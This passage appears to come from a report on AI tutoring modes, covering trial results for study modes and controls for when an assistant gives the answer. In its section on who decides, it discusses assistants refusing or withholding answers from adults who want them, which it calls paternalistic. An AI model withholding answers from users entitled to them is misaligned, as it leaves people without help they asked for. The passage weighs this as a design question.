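Stronger students benefited more. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD that a student scored above average at the start. If the same pattern holds below the average, a student one SD below it would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The guided version of ChatGPT in the Chinese analytics courses also helped students more when they already knew the material.

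*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of students' questions asking for solutions fell from 25% in the first week of the trial to 10% in the last. As with Khanmigo, students may just have learned that asking didn't work. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had requested. That is much higher than the typical take-up of optional software, but here the teacher had made the mode part of the lesson.

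In OpenAI's own trial, study mode helped in microeconomics but not clearly in neuroscience, where technical problems reduced the time some students spent on the subject. Neither that trial nor Google's included a group that used the ordinary assistant, so they can't show whether students would do worse if they switched the mode off.

### Who decides when to give the answer

An adult who asks for an answer usually has a reason, and refusing to give it implies that the assistant knows better. According to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, people use Guided Learning for job interviews and plant care as well as exams. Someone with a wilting fern may want to learn about soil, or may just want to know how much to water it. Refusing to answer someone who just wants the amount is paternalistic and rather pointless, since they can get it from another chatbot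 in seconds.

This objection is weaker when learners want the restriction themselves, like the chess players who chose future training without tips. An assistant that withheld the move would override what they wanted in the moment but follow what they wanted when they thought about it beforehand. Which wish should count depends partly on how much the person stands to lose and how easily they can change their mind.

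The objection is even weaker in schools, where teachers already decide what help students may use on an exercise. A 13-year-old who wants to finish early also has less claim to the solution than an adult does. But a general assistant often can't tell whether it is talking to a child or an adult.

Letting users override the default avoids accusations of paternalism, but it may protect few of the people who need protection. An optional guardrail was enough for the programming students who never pressed "See Solution", but not for the chess players. Hints that are off by default reach only people who look for them, and if hints are on by default, the students most inclined to copy will probably be the first to switch them off.

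Developers have other options between refusing and giving way:

| Control | Who decides | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the user's goal | The user, at the start | General assistants for adults | A user in a hurry can name whatever goal gets the answer |
| Releasing the answer after a delay or an attempt | The developer sets the condition and the learner meets it | Practice problems | Learners can wait it out or send a token attempt |
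| A setting that the teacher controls | The teacher | Classes and set homework | Students can open another chatbot |

If an assistant asks users what their goal is, they have to send an extra message. An assistant can avoid this by inferring the goal, as the router that Shen and colleagues built does, but it could mistake a moment of frustration for a lasting preference for answers.

If a tutor delays giving the answer, requiring an attempt first looks more promising than requiring a wait, given the results on productive failure and because waiting showed no clear benefit in the Berlin experiment. Follow-up problems, as in the Tennessee software's strict rule, would give learners less reason to make a token attempt.

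Teachers can make judgments that can't be written into a fixed rule, and they sometimes use their control to withhold less help. The ClassAid instructor and the Eedi supervisors both did this when students were struggling or losing patience. This flexibility is harder to provide for homework, when the teacher isn't there to see who is stuck.

Adults without a teacher could set their own lock, for example by telling the assistant to withhold full solutions until after a test. The chess players without a button improved more, which suggests that a lock might help, but those players hadn't chosen the restriction and couldn't lift it. Learners who set their own lock could still get solutions from another chatbot, and none of these studies tested how many would.
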